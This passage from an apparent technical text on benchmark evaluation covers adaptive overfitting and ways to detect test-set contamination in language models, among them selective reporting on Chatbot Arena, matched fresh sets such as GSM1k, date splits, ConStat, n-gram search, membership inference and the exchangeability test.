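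Hardt later found a way to mislead the original algorithm and fixed it by adding random noise to the comparisons and the posted scores (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017). This also lowered the error bound from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). For 10,000 items, the bound falls from 4.6 points to 2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

### The reusable holdout

The Ladder suits a contest with a leaderboard, while Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, is meant for a developer who wants to check many ideas against one held-out set during development. The developer never sees the held-out data and instead submits each idea to a program that has access to it. The program compares the system's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are within a threshold of each other, the program returns the training figure. Otherwise, it returns the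 held-out figure with a little random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning results.

With a threshold of 4 points, a system that scores 84% in training and 82% on the held-out set gets the reply "84%", so the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. A system that scores 84% and 76% gets a reply near 76%, and the budget shrinks. The program also adds noise to the threshold so developers can't work out a held-out score by submitting slightly different systems until the answer changes.

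The number of questions a developer may ask can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted ideas grows more slowly than the square of that size. The proof uses differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's record. If no answer depends noticeably on any single item, a developer can't use the answers to fit the quirks of individual items. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the random-noise experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true 50%. They used a smaller threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that result.

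An error of 4 points is acceptable for rejecting bad ideas during development, but it is larger than B's lead over A. Thresholdout is therefore a poor way to rank close competitors. Ranking them still requires a final test that nobody has used to make decisions.

### Why practice has looked better than theory

Most benchmarks use neither method and report every score. According to the theory, years of this could badly inflate the results. Researchers tested this prediction on ImageNet, whose 50,000 test images had by then been used for hundreds of published results and probably thousands of unpublished trials.

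In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test by following the original procedure, and models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. The pattern of losses doesn't fit overfitting from repeated testing, which should have hurt the newest models most, since their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and gains on the old test went with even larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

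One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. If a hundred models fail on mostly the same items, chance affects their scores in similar ways, so a developer who picks the highest scorer gains little from luck. Blum and Hardt found that the best entries in the photo contest failed on roughly the same photos.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) offer another explanation in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. The random-answer method works so well on yes-or-no questions because half of all guesses are right. If each item has m equally plausible answers, a developer needs at least about m times as many tests to inflate a score by the same amount. The researchers deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels, by using a good model to narrow each image to a few likely labels. They gained only about 3 points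 from 5,000 tests. By the same reasoning, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions should be easier to overfit than one with open answers.

Developers' habits also help limit overfitting. Blum and Hardt point out that a developer who uses the test only to check whether a new system scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even on an ordinary leaderboard.

These findings are good evidence that ordinary research on large test sets stays far from the worst case. They are weaker evidence about a 500-item set. It has a hundredth of ImageNet's items, so chance errors in its scores are about ten times as large. A developer who runs an automated search over thousands of prompts or settings also uses the scores far more than a researcher who checks a few ideas a week.

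### Reporting the best of many variants

A developer can inflate a score without any chain of decisions, by testing several finished variants and publishing only the highest result. On a 500-item test, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.05 points. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average exceed the truth by these amounts:

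| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess on the 500-item test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 points |

Ten equally able variants are thus enough to produce a lead like B's. Variants of one model usually share many mistakes, which reduces the effect. If each pair of the ten disagrees on 13% of items, the expected excess is 1.8 points.

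When the variants differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose that ten variants have true abilities with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that chance adds errors with the same standard deviation. The top scorer will lead the average by about 4.4 points, half from ability and half from luck. Retesting the winner on new items will, on average, reduce its lead to the 2.2 points that come from ability.

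### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena isn't a frozen set, because its visitors bring new questions every day, but its scores also contain chance errors that a developer can select on in the same way. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased variants under false names and didn't have to publish the results. Meta had 27 such variants on the site in the period before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. A later summary of the paper adds that one provider tested 27 private variants and then released a single model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

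The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much anyone gained. To estimate the effect, they submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also ran a simulation. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

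Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

Arena, as the platform now calls itself, disputed most of the findings. It replied that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, objects that the simulation counted as bias both picking a lucky score and picking a variant that is truly better. It argues that helping developers pick better variants is part of a benchmark's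 job.

The note is right about the simulation, whose results depend on how far apart the researchers assumed the variants to be. But the overlapping intervals don't rebut the complaint about identical copies. The 17-point gap between the copies was probably due to chance, and a company benefits from such chance differences if it is allowed to publish the higher score and drop the lower one.

Estimates of the gain from luck alone also differ less than they appear to in the argument. A gain of 11 points from 50 equal variants implies a standard error of about 5 points for each score. The Aya-Vision-8B scores had margins of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11, which would make the best of 50 about 24 points too high. Selection among equal variants therefore adds perhaps 10 to 25 points, depending on the number of votes, which can move a model several places but is well short of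 100 points.

New votes slowly reduce the excess in a model's score that came from luck. If a model enters with 3,000 votes from private testing and then collects 2,000 more, about 60% of that excess remains if the old votes still count. The excess is greatest on launch day, when the ranking gets the most attention.

Some of the real gains may also be narrow. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the platform said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The platform then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. A high score for the customised model could accurately measure what voters like and still mislead anyone who planned to use the public version.

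Singh and colleagues found that private testing has another advantage, which is that each variant also collects visitors' questions. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so training on one month's questions can help a model with the next month's. Increasing the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an automated judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training would have raised a score on the live site. It does show that a model can improve a great deal on Arena-style questions without improving on exam questions.

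The platform has since changed some of its rules. In its first reply, it promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) applies a similar label to every model tested before release, but requires only "enough fresh votes". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026) adds that nobody can stop a public model's test once the test has begun. A company that lists a model shortly before its release must also confirm in writing that the released version will be identical.

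These rules deal with the customised Llama model and with part of the luck. They leave out the two changes that would have limited selection most directly, both of which Singh and colleagues had requested: publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Willison had also complained that the platform's first response avoided the question of unpublished scores. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately, which Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the same policy, also allows. Readers can see that a score is preliminary, but not whether it was the best of two or 27, so they can't estimate how much of it is luck.

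## Comparing scores on an exposed set with scores on a fresh one

An evaluator can find out how much a model's score depends on a particular set of items by testing the model on new ones. The original items are called the exposed set because developers or models may have seen them. The new items form a matched fresh set, written to the same specification and difficulty and kept secret. If the model does much worse on the fresh set, exposure may account for part of its original score.

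The evaluator runs the exposed and fresh sets at the same time, with the same harness and judge. A lenient grader or a better prompt then raises both scores and has little effect on the gap between them. Gaming can also leave the gap unchanged, because vague answers that fool the judge on one set will usually fool it on the other. The remaining explanations for a gap are contamination, adaptive overfitting to the exposed set, chance, and a fresh set that is harder than the exposed one.

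### How much the gap has grown

An older model that can't have seen the exposed set helps to rule out a difference in difficulty. Suppose the old model scores 60% on the exposed set and 58% on the fresh one, while a new model scores 80% and 70%. The evaluator subtracts the old model's gap from the new model's:

(80 − 70) − (60 − 58) = 8 points

This calculation is called a difference in differences. The old model's 2-point drop estimates how much harder the fresh set is, and the remaining 8 points of the new model's drop estimate how much exposure raised its score. The new model still scores 12 points higher than the old one on fresh items, so most of its 20-point lead on the exposed set was real.

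With 1,000 items in each set and independent errors, the variances of the four scores add up:

SE = √((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.42 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30)/1,000) ≈ 2.9 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2 to 14 points. But the errors usually aren't independent, because both models answer the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. The evaluator can use the item-by-item formula for each set and add the results:

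SE = √((q₁ − δ₁²)/n₁ + (q₂ − δ₂²)/n₂)

As before, q is the share of items on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the lead. Subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the exposed and fresh sets. If the models disagree on 30% of the exposed items and 26% of the fresh ones, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. It often falls further if each fresh item is a rewrite of an exposed one, because the evaluator can then compare the two versions directly.

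The test needs many items to detect small effects. Models A and B scored 80% and 83% on the 500 exposed items. If the fresh set is the same size and the models disagree on 13% of items, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the test can reliably detect only an exposure effect of about 6.4 points or more. If exposure accounted for B's entire 3-point lead, detecting this reliably would require about 2,260 items in each set.

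The calculation also assumes that a difference in difficulty between the sets affects both models equally. Suppose 8% of the exposed items are ones that only the new model can solve, and the fresh set replaces them with items that neither model can solve. The new model loses 8 points and the old one loses none, which is the same result that exposure would produce. A good comparison model is therefore unexposed and about as capable as the new one, and such models are rare.

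### GSM1k

The best-known matched set for language models is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI describe in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wanted to know whether models had overfitted GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The replication of ImageNet was a major inspiration for their work.

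Annotators looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps, without help from language models. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if their answer differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then removed 170 so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

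Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8k. Annotators shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets. These results suggest that GSM1k was no harder, but the evidence is limited. A test of 14 people solving about four problems each could easily miss a moderate difference, and the two models were weak.

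The largest drop from GSM8k to GSM1k was 8 points. (Haimes and colleagues, discussed below, cite a maximum of 13 from an earlier version of the GSM1k paper.) For a model that scores around 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so chance doesn't explain a drop of 8. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

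A small gap doesn't show that a model never saw GSM8k. A model that can solve 95% of new problems has at most 5 points to gain from memorising old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the problems out of only that model's training data. They suggested that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen some of the answers.

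A gap between the two scores doesn't prove that a model saw the test items. One of the most overfitted models showed few direct signs of having memorised them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen model versions by their GSM8k scores. Overfitted models could still reason. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

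GSM1k is now of limited use for testing new models. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8k in 2024. Scale AI also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it.

### A retrospective holdout for TruthfulQA

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for how closely the fresh set must match the original. They built a "retro-holdout" for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. A retro-holdout is a fresh set that could pass for a held-back part of the original benchmark.

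For each new question, the writers drew an original one at random and imitated its topic, sentence structure and answer options. They advise avoiding facts and cultural references from after the original's release, and even recommend including similar mistakes. They didn't use language models, which might have introduced their own patterns.

The researchers couldn't reproduce all of TruthfulQA. Its makers had selected many questions by discarding those that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, and that version is no longer available. The researchers therefore used only unfiltered questions about misconceptions.

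The new set had to pass four checks, each at the 5% significance level:

| Check | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap of three models from before TruthfulQA's release | 1.2 to 3.3 points | 0 |
| A trained classifier tells the sets apart | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Average similarity in meaning between questions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

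Passing means only that the checks found no difference. Two of the three older models had margins of 7 to 8 points on their score gaps, so this check couldn't rule out a moderate difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues also point out that such models might score equally well on two sets of different difficulty because they can't answer the harder questions in either. A primary-school pupil might likewise do equally well on two mathematics exams even if one has university questions where the other has secondary-school ones.

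They then tested 20 models and found inflation of up to 16 points. Scores were higher on the public questions than on the new ones by 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Unlike on GSM1k, leading commercial models showed large gaps. The two results are compatible, because skill at arithmetic lets a model solve a new problem, while knowing that one popular belief is false does little to help it judge another.

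The researchers conclude that "evaluation gaming" is undeniably happening, but they use the term for any process that raises a benchmark score higher than a model's practical usefulness justifies. Their results are good evidence that models were exposed to the questions, but they are not evidence that developers intended this. Parts of the new set went online in January 2024, so the researchers vouch for it only for models trained on earlier data.

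The checks covered the 50 GSM1k problems that were public at the time, and a classifier could tell these from GSM8k problems slightly more often than chance. A classifier can pick up on wording that doesn't affect difficulty, so this result doesn't mean the GSM1k problems were harder.

### Splitting items by date

Writing a matched set takes a lot of work. An easier method is to collect dated items and compare a model's scores on those from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does this with programming contest problems published since May 2023. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on problems from after its November cutoff. The drops were mostly confined to problems from one website, LeetCode, and other models showed no drop as sharp, so it is unlikely that the later problems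 were simply harder.

*MathArena* (2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Many models scored 10 to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than their 2025 results would suggest. The paper also found similar versions of eight of the 2025 problems already online, so even new competition problems may not be entirely new. These eight were mostly easy and didn't affect the overall results.

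Splitting by date is harder with current models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of later tasks. DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot state no cutoff in the review's sources. A single cutoff date can also be misleading. Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training data ends in September 2025, but the data for its later training extends to May 2026.

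There can be too few fresh items to support a conclusion. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, had only three items from after GPT-5.4's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76.5% on later items and 59.6% on earlier ones, and GPT-5.2 showed an even larger gap in the same direction. *ORQA* takes the lack of a general drop across its 15 models as a sign that contamination is unlikely. But Claude Opus 4.6's 17-point rise suggests that the later items were easier, which could hide a sizeable effect of exposure.

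Topics also change over time. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found a difference of only 1.6 points between GPT-4.1's results for earlier and later periods, with an interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The paper warns that this interval doesn't show how large the effect of contamination could be, because the periods differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of household economic behaviour, reduces the problem by taking its earlier and later items from the same nine tasks. The 454 later items were released since July 2026, after the June cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1.

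Another solution is a baseline that training data can't affect. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research ideas from language models with papers published in 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which has a March 2026 cutoff, matched the citations of later papers better than those of earlier ones. Papers by human researchers showed the same pattern, so the difference came from the reference papers, not the model.

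### Why older questions can look contaminated

Models can do better on questions from before their training cutoff without having seen the answers. The forecasting study *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were more accurate on events from before their cutoffs, by 5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet. On the 94 questions whose outcomes no model could have seen, Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth. The paper attributes the changes to contamination.

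*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a higher score on older questions may not be due to contamination. The study tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. It then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which the usual check would count as contamination. They did better because their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months.

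Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator with only scores and dates can't separate this effect, which they call recency, from the effect of leaked answers. A model that does equally well on both sides of its cutoff may still have seen leaked answers. The evaluator needs outside information, and Zhang and Stadie suggest two sources.

This comparison requires an accurate cutoff date for the model's training data. Reports about an event keep appearing for months, so the training data may contain little about events from the last weeks before the cutoff. Ordinary knowledge should therefore fade gradually, while leaked answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in scores there is evidence of a leak. The method can miss leaks of older answers.

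A second model that couldn't have seen the answers to questions from before or after the date can also serve as a control. The change in its score reflects differences in recency and difficulty, so subtracting it from the first model's change removes those effects (a difference in differences). This works only if recency affects both models in the same way. If the second model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the estimated leak will be too large.

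Zhang and Stadie used these methods on leading models and found one sudden change at a cutoff, which looked like a leak. In five models with better scores before the cutoff, they found no significant leak at the dates they tested. This is evidence against large leaks near those dates, but the methods could have missed small or older ones.

Even a partial leak can substantially distort a model's score. Suppose a model would give a 60% chance to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.16. If hints in the training data raise its forecast to 80%, halfway to certainty, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.04.

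### Using many models to correct for difficulty

ConStat, a statistical test by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), replaces the single old model with a group of reference models. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator runs the reference models on the original benchmark and on a comparison set.
2. A curve through the results shows what score on the original usually goes with a given score on the comparison set.
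3. The evaluator uses the curve to predict the suspect model's original score from its score on the comparison set.
4. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is the estimated inflation. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the models and items shows how uncertain the estimate is.

In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the comparison set, and the curve predicts 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the two scores would give only 12 points, because the comparison set is much easier.

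The choice of fresh set determines what the comparison can detect. Reworded items show whether a model's score depends on the exact wording, and new items of the same kind show whether it depends on the particular questions. A different benchmark for the same ability shows whether the model's skill is limited to the original benchmark.

Dekoninck and colleagues tried the method on 61 models that they deliberately trained on benchmark items or rewordings of them. Using new items as the comparison, they detected 98% of these models, and their estimates closely followed the true score inflation. Among well-known models, they found inflation of about 8 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8k and 7 for Llama 3 70B on ARC, a set of science questions.

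If most of the reference models have seen the benchmark too, ConStat measures only how much more the suspect model gained than they did. It also defines contamination as any inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause, so a positive result can't show whether the model saw the items or its developers overfitted to them through repeated testing.

### Rewritten items

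Rewording the exposed items takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the subject the same, but it can change how hard they are. Xiao and Cheng (2026) reanalysed the ConStat data in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, uncontaminated base models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. Without correcting for this drop, an evaluator would have judged nearly every model contaminated.

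After correcting for this, they compared rankings of 47 public models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. The rankings on original and reworded items were almost identical (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. On newly generated items the correlation was 0.972. Exposure seems to have helped most of these models by similar amounts or hardly at all. But the score of a single heavily exposed model can still mislead readers. A model that the ConStat researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8k test items fell 17 places when scored on reworded items.

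A model can also apply what it learned from an item to close copies of it. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, tested this with 2,048 small programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one was recorded only in a private list. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task had one version that had seen its answer and one that hadn't.

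Exposure raised scores on the original tasks by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two programming languages, averaging 6.3. The average gain was also 6.3 points on reworded tasks, and it was 4.1 on tasks with a changed structure. An evaluator who compared only the original and reworded tasks would have found almost no gap and might have concluded that a contaminated model was clean.

The size of the gain won't apply to ordinary benchmarks, because an unexposed model could only guess in this experiment and the training data contained each answer 64 times, 32 in each of two formats. But the experiment shows that a zero gap on rewrites isn't evidence of clean training. Newly written items are a better check, as the reanalysis by Xiao and Cheng confirms. Models trained on reworded test items passed the comparison between original and reworded versions, but scored about 33 points higher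 on the reworded items than on new ones.

Rewriting questions can also hide the drop in scores that a date split is meant to detect. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping their solutions. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop in scores after their cutoffs. A benchmark of questions that a language model wrote from older material may therefore show no drop even when the tested models have seen that material.

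### Practice on the type of task

Developers can also raise a score by training on the kind of task in a benchmark, without using any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. With the same training compute, models from after November 2023 outscored earlier ones by 7 points on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points on GSM8K.

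The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

Memorised items are an unlikely explanation, at least for MMLU. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers measured which answer each model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as in MMLU. The questions were the same, so the newer models were probably better at the multiple-choice format.

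This kind of practice can make a comparison with a fresh set misleading in two ways. If the fresh set has the same format, practice raises both scores and leaves no gap, even though the model may be no better at the same task in another form. If the format differs, practice can produce a gap even when the model has never seen any of the exposed items. ConStat estimated 36 points of inflation for Phi-2 when it compared GSM8k with MathQA, another set of mathematics problems. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format was responsible, because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8k but had to answer MathQA immediately.

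An evaluator can separate these effects better with two fresh sets, one in the original format and one that tests the same ability in a different format. A drop on the first suggests that the model depends on the particular items or close imitations of them. A drop only on the second suggests that the model was trained on the format, if comparable models don't show the same drop. Giving every model the same extra training is a more direct check, but companies often don't give outsiders enough access to their best models to do this.

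## Finding traces of test items in a model's training

A drop in score on fresh items suggests that a model depends on a particular test set, but it doesn't prove that the model was trained on any of that set's items. Evidence of that has to come from the training data or from traces the data left in the model. Developers can search their own training data, but outsiders usually have only the finished model to test, and many companies don't even reveal the probabilities it assigns to words.

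### Searching the training data

The usual method is to search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that appear in both the test items and the training text. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a project that translated training text into 36 languages, describes a typical procedure. The software puts each test set into a uniform format and indexes its runs of 8 to 13 tokens. It then processes every training document the same way and removes whatever matches. The project searched the English originals before translating them, because a translated test item no longer matches the English one.

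A match proves that the matching text was in the data, but that text may be harmless. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reading test SQuAD contains passages from Wikipedia, so a search for SQuAD text can flag ordinary encyclopedia articles. Finding no match rules out only close copies of the benchmarks that the developer chose to index. A quiz page that asks "When was the Suez Canal opened?" shares only three consecutive words with the question in the running example.

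Embedding search catches more rewordings, but *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) found that translated test items could escape both kinds of search and raise scores greatly.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much the standard filters miss. They studied Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and embedded 1% of the data from its main training and all the data from its later training. A Gemini model then checked the closest matches to the test items for "semantic duplicates", training examples that would teach a model enough to solve the test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. The best published filter removed only 6.5%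 of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

These figures depend on a broad definition. One of the MBPP duplicates is a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of code is likely to include. Models also learn to program by practising such exercises, so it is debatable whether this counts as contamination. The case is much clearer for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders could find only because the data was public.

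### Membership tests and the problem of dates

An auditor who can't see the training data may still be able to see the probability that the model gives each token. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability may be a trace of exposure. Min-K% Prob, a test introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), looks only at the least likely tokens in a text:

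Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum covers the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of these tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very unlikely, while a text from its training contains fewer. Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20. If the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is −3.8. If they have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score is −1.4, which suggests that the text was in the model's training data.

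A predictable sentence also scores high, even if the model has never seen it. Researchers therefore try such tests on models with known training data and report the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

Some early membership tests succeeded because of how researchers had chosen the texts. In WikiMIA, a widely used collection, the seen texts are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the unseen texts are pages from after the start of 2023. Anyone can separate many of them by looking for dates. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) describes classifiers that separate seen from unseen texts without using a language model. They beat the best published membership tests on all eight datasets in the study.

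*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared Wikipedia articles held out of a model's training with articles from after 2023. The model had been trained on neither group, but Min-K% Prob still separated them. Newer articles contain names and events to which an older model assigns low probability, and the test treats low probability as a sign that text was not in the training data. An auditor who compares a 2021 benchmark with control questions from 2026 could likewise mistake a difference in age for evidence that the model was trained on the benchmark.

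Moving the dates forward doesn't help. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) uses an updated collection, WikiMIA-24, and acknowledges that it probably has the same flaw. A fair test draws seen and unseen texts at random from the same source and period. Duan and colleagues, cited in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), found that the two groups are then hard to separate in modern models. A high membership score for a single item is therefore weak evidence of exposure, and a low score doesn't rule it out.

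### The exchangeability test

Oren and colleagues' test uses the order of the items instead. Suppose a benchmark's makers shuffled 1,000 questions before publishing them in one file. A model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other, unless it learned which question follows which by training on the file.

The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the test set. The test also assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the makers wrote the file. If both are true, the published order is just another random shuffle. The auditor measures how probable the model finds the whole file in its published order and in m shuffled orders, and calculates

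p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1)/(m + 1)

If a model assigns none of 99 shuffled orders of the test items a higher probability than the published order, p is 0.01. An auditor who reports contamination only when p is 0.05 or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of unexposed models. Ordinary membership tests don't offer this guarantee, which requires no knowledge of the training data.

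With m shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the test set into about 50 parts. For each part, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. This version can give tiny p-values with far less computation, but its guarantee is only approximate for a finite test set.

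"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" tried its detection test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The test missed all three sets that appeared once and detected all seven that appeared 10 to 100 times, with p-values of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies. The paper also applied the test to four public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. Across about 30 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, so the paper treats the result as borderline.

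The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random. On 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, the test flagged GPT-2 or BioMedLM. Neither model can have seen the questions, because GPT-2 is older than MMLU and BioMedLM was trained only on medical papers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the test on several 7-billion-parameter models and reported contamination by four multilingual benchmarks. One of these, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps them together, even a model that never saw the file may assign a higher probability to the published order, so the result needs a control like BioMedLM.

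If the benchmark was properly shuffled before publication, a positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its published order. After a negative result, the model may still have trained on a single copy of the file, a reshuffled copy, reworded items, or items scattered across many web pages.

### Tests that use only the model's answers

For the many commercial models that return text without probabilities, the simplest test is to give the model the start of an item and ask for the rest. The leaked items that lost ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base first place, described earlier, were ones it had written out in full. A long, exact continuation that nobody could predict is strong evidence of exposure, but a short or formulaic one isn't. A model that can't recite an item may still have been trained on it.

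For multiple-choice questions, the auditor can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. TS-Guessing, a method listed in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), uses this idea. A capable model can work out the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one, unless the option is easy to guess, such as a missing 16 after 2, 4 and 8. To account for such options, the auditor should run the same test on new questions of the same kind and compare the success rates. A low rate may only mean that the model misunderstood the unusual instruction.

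The auditor can also ask the model for a benchmark's canary string. If the string has 32 random hexadecimal digits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a model that reproduces it without help has almost certainly seen it. But the model may have read the string in an article about canaries and never seen the test items. If the model can't produce the string, that is weak evidence of clean training, because it may have seen copies of the items that didn't include the string. Models also forget rare text. Oren and colleagues cite research in which memorisation tests began to work once the training data contained 10 to 30 copies of a text.

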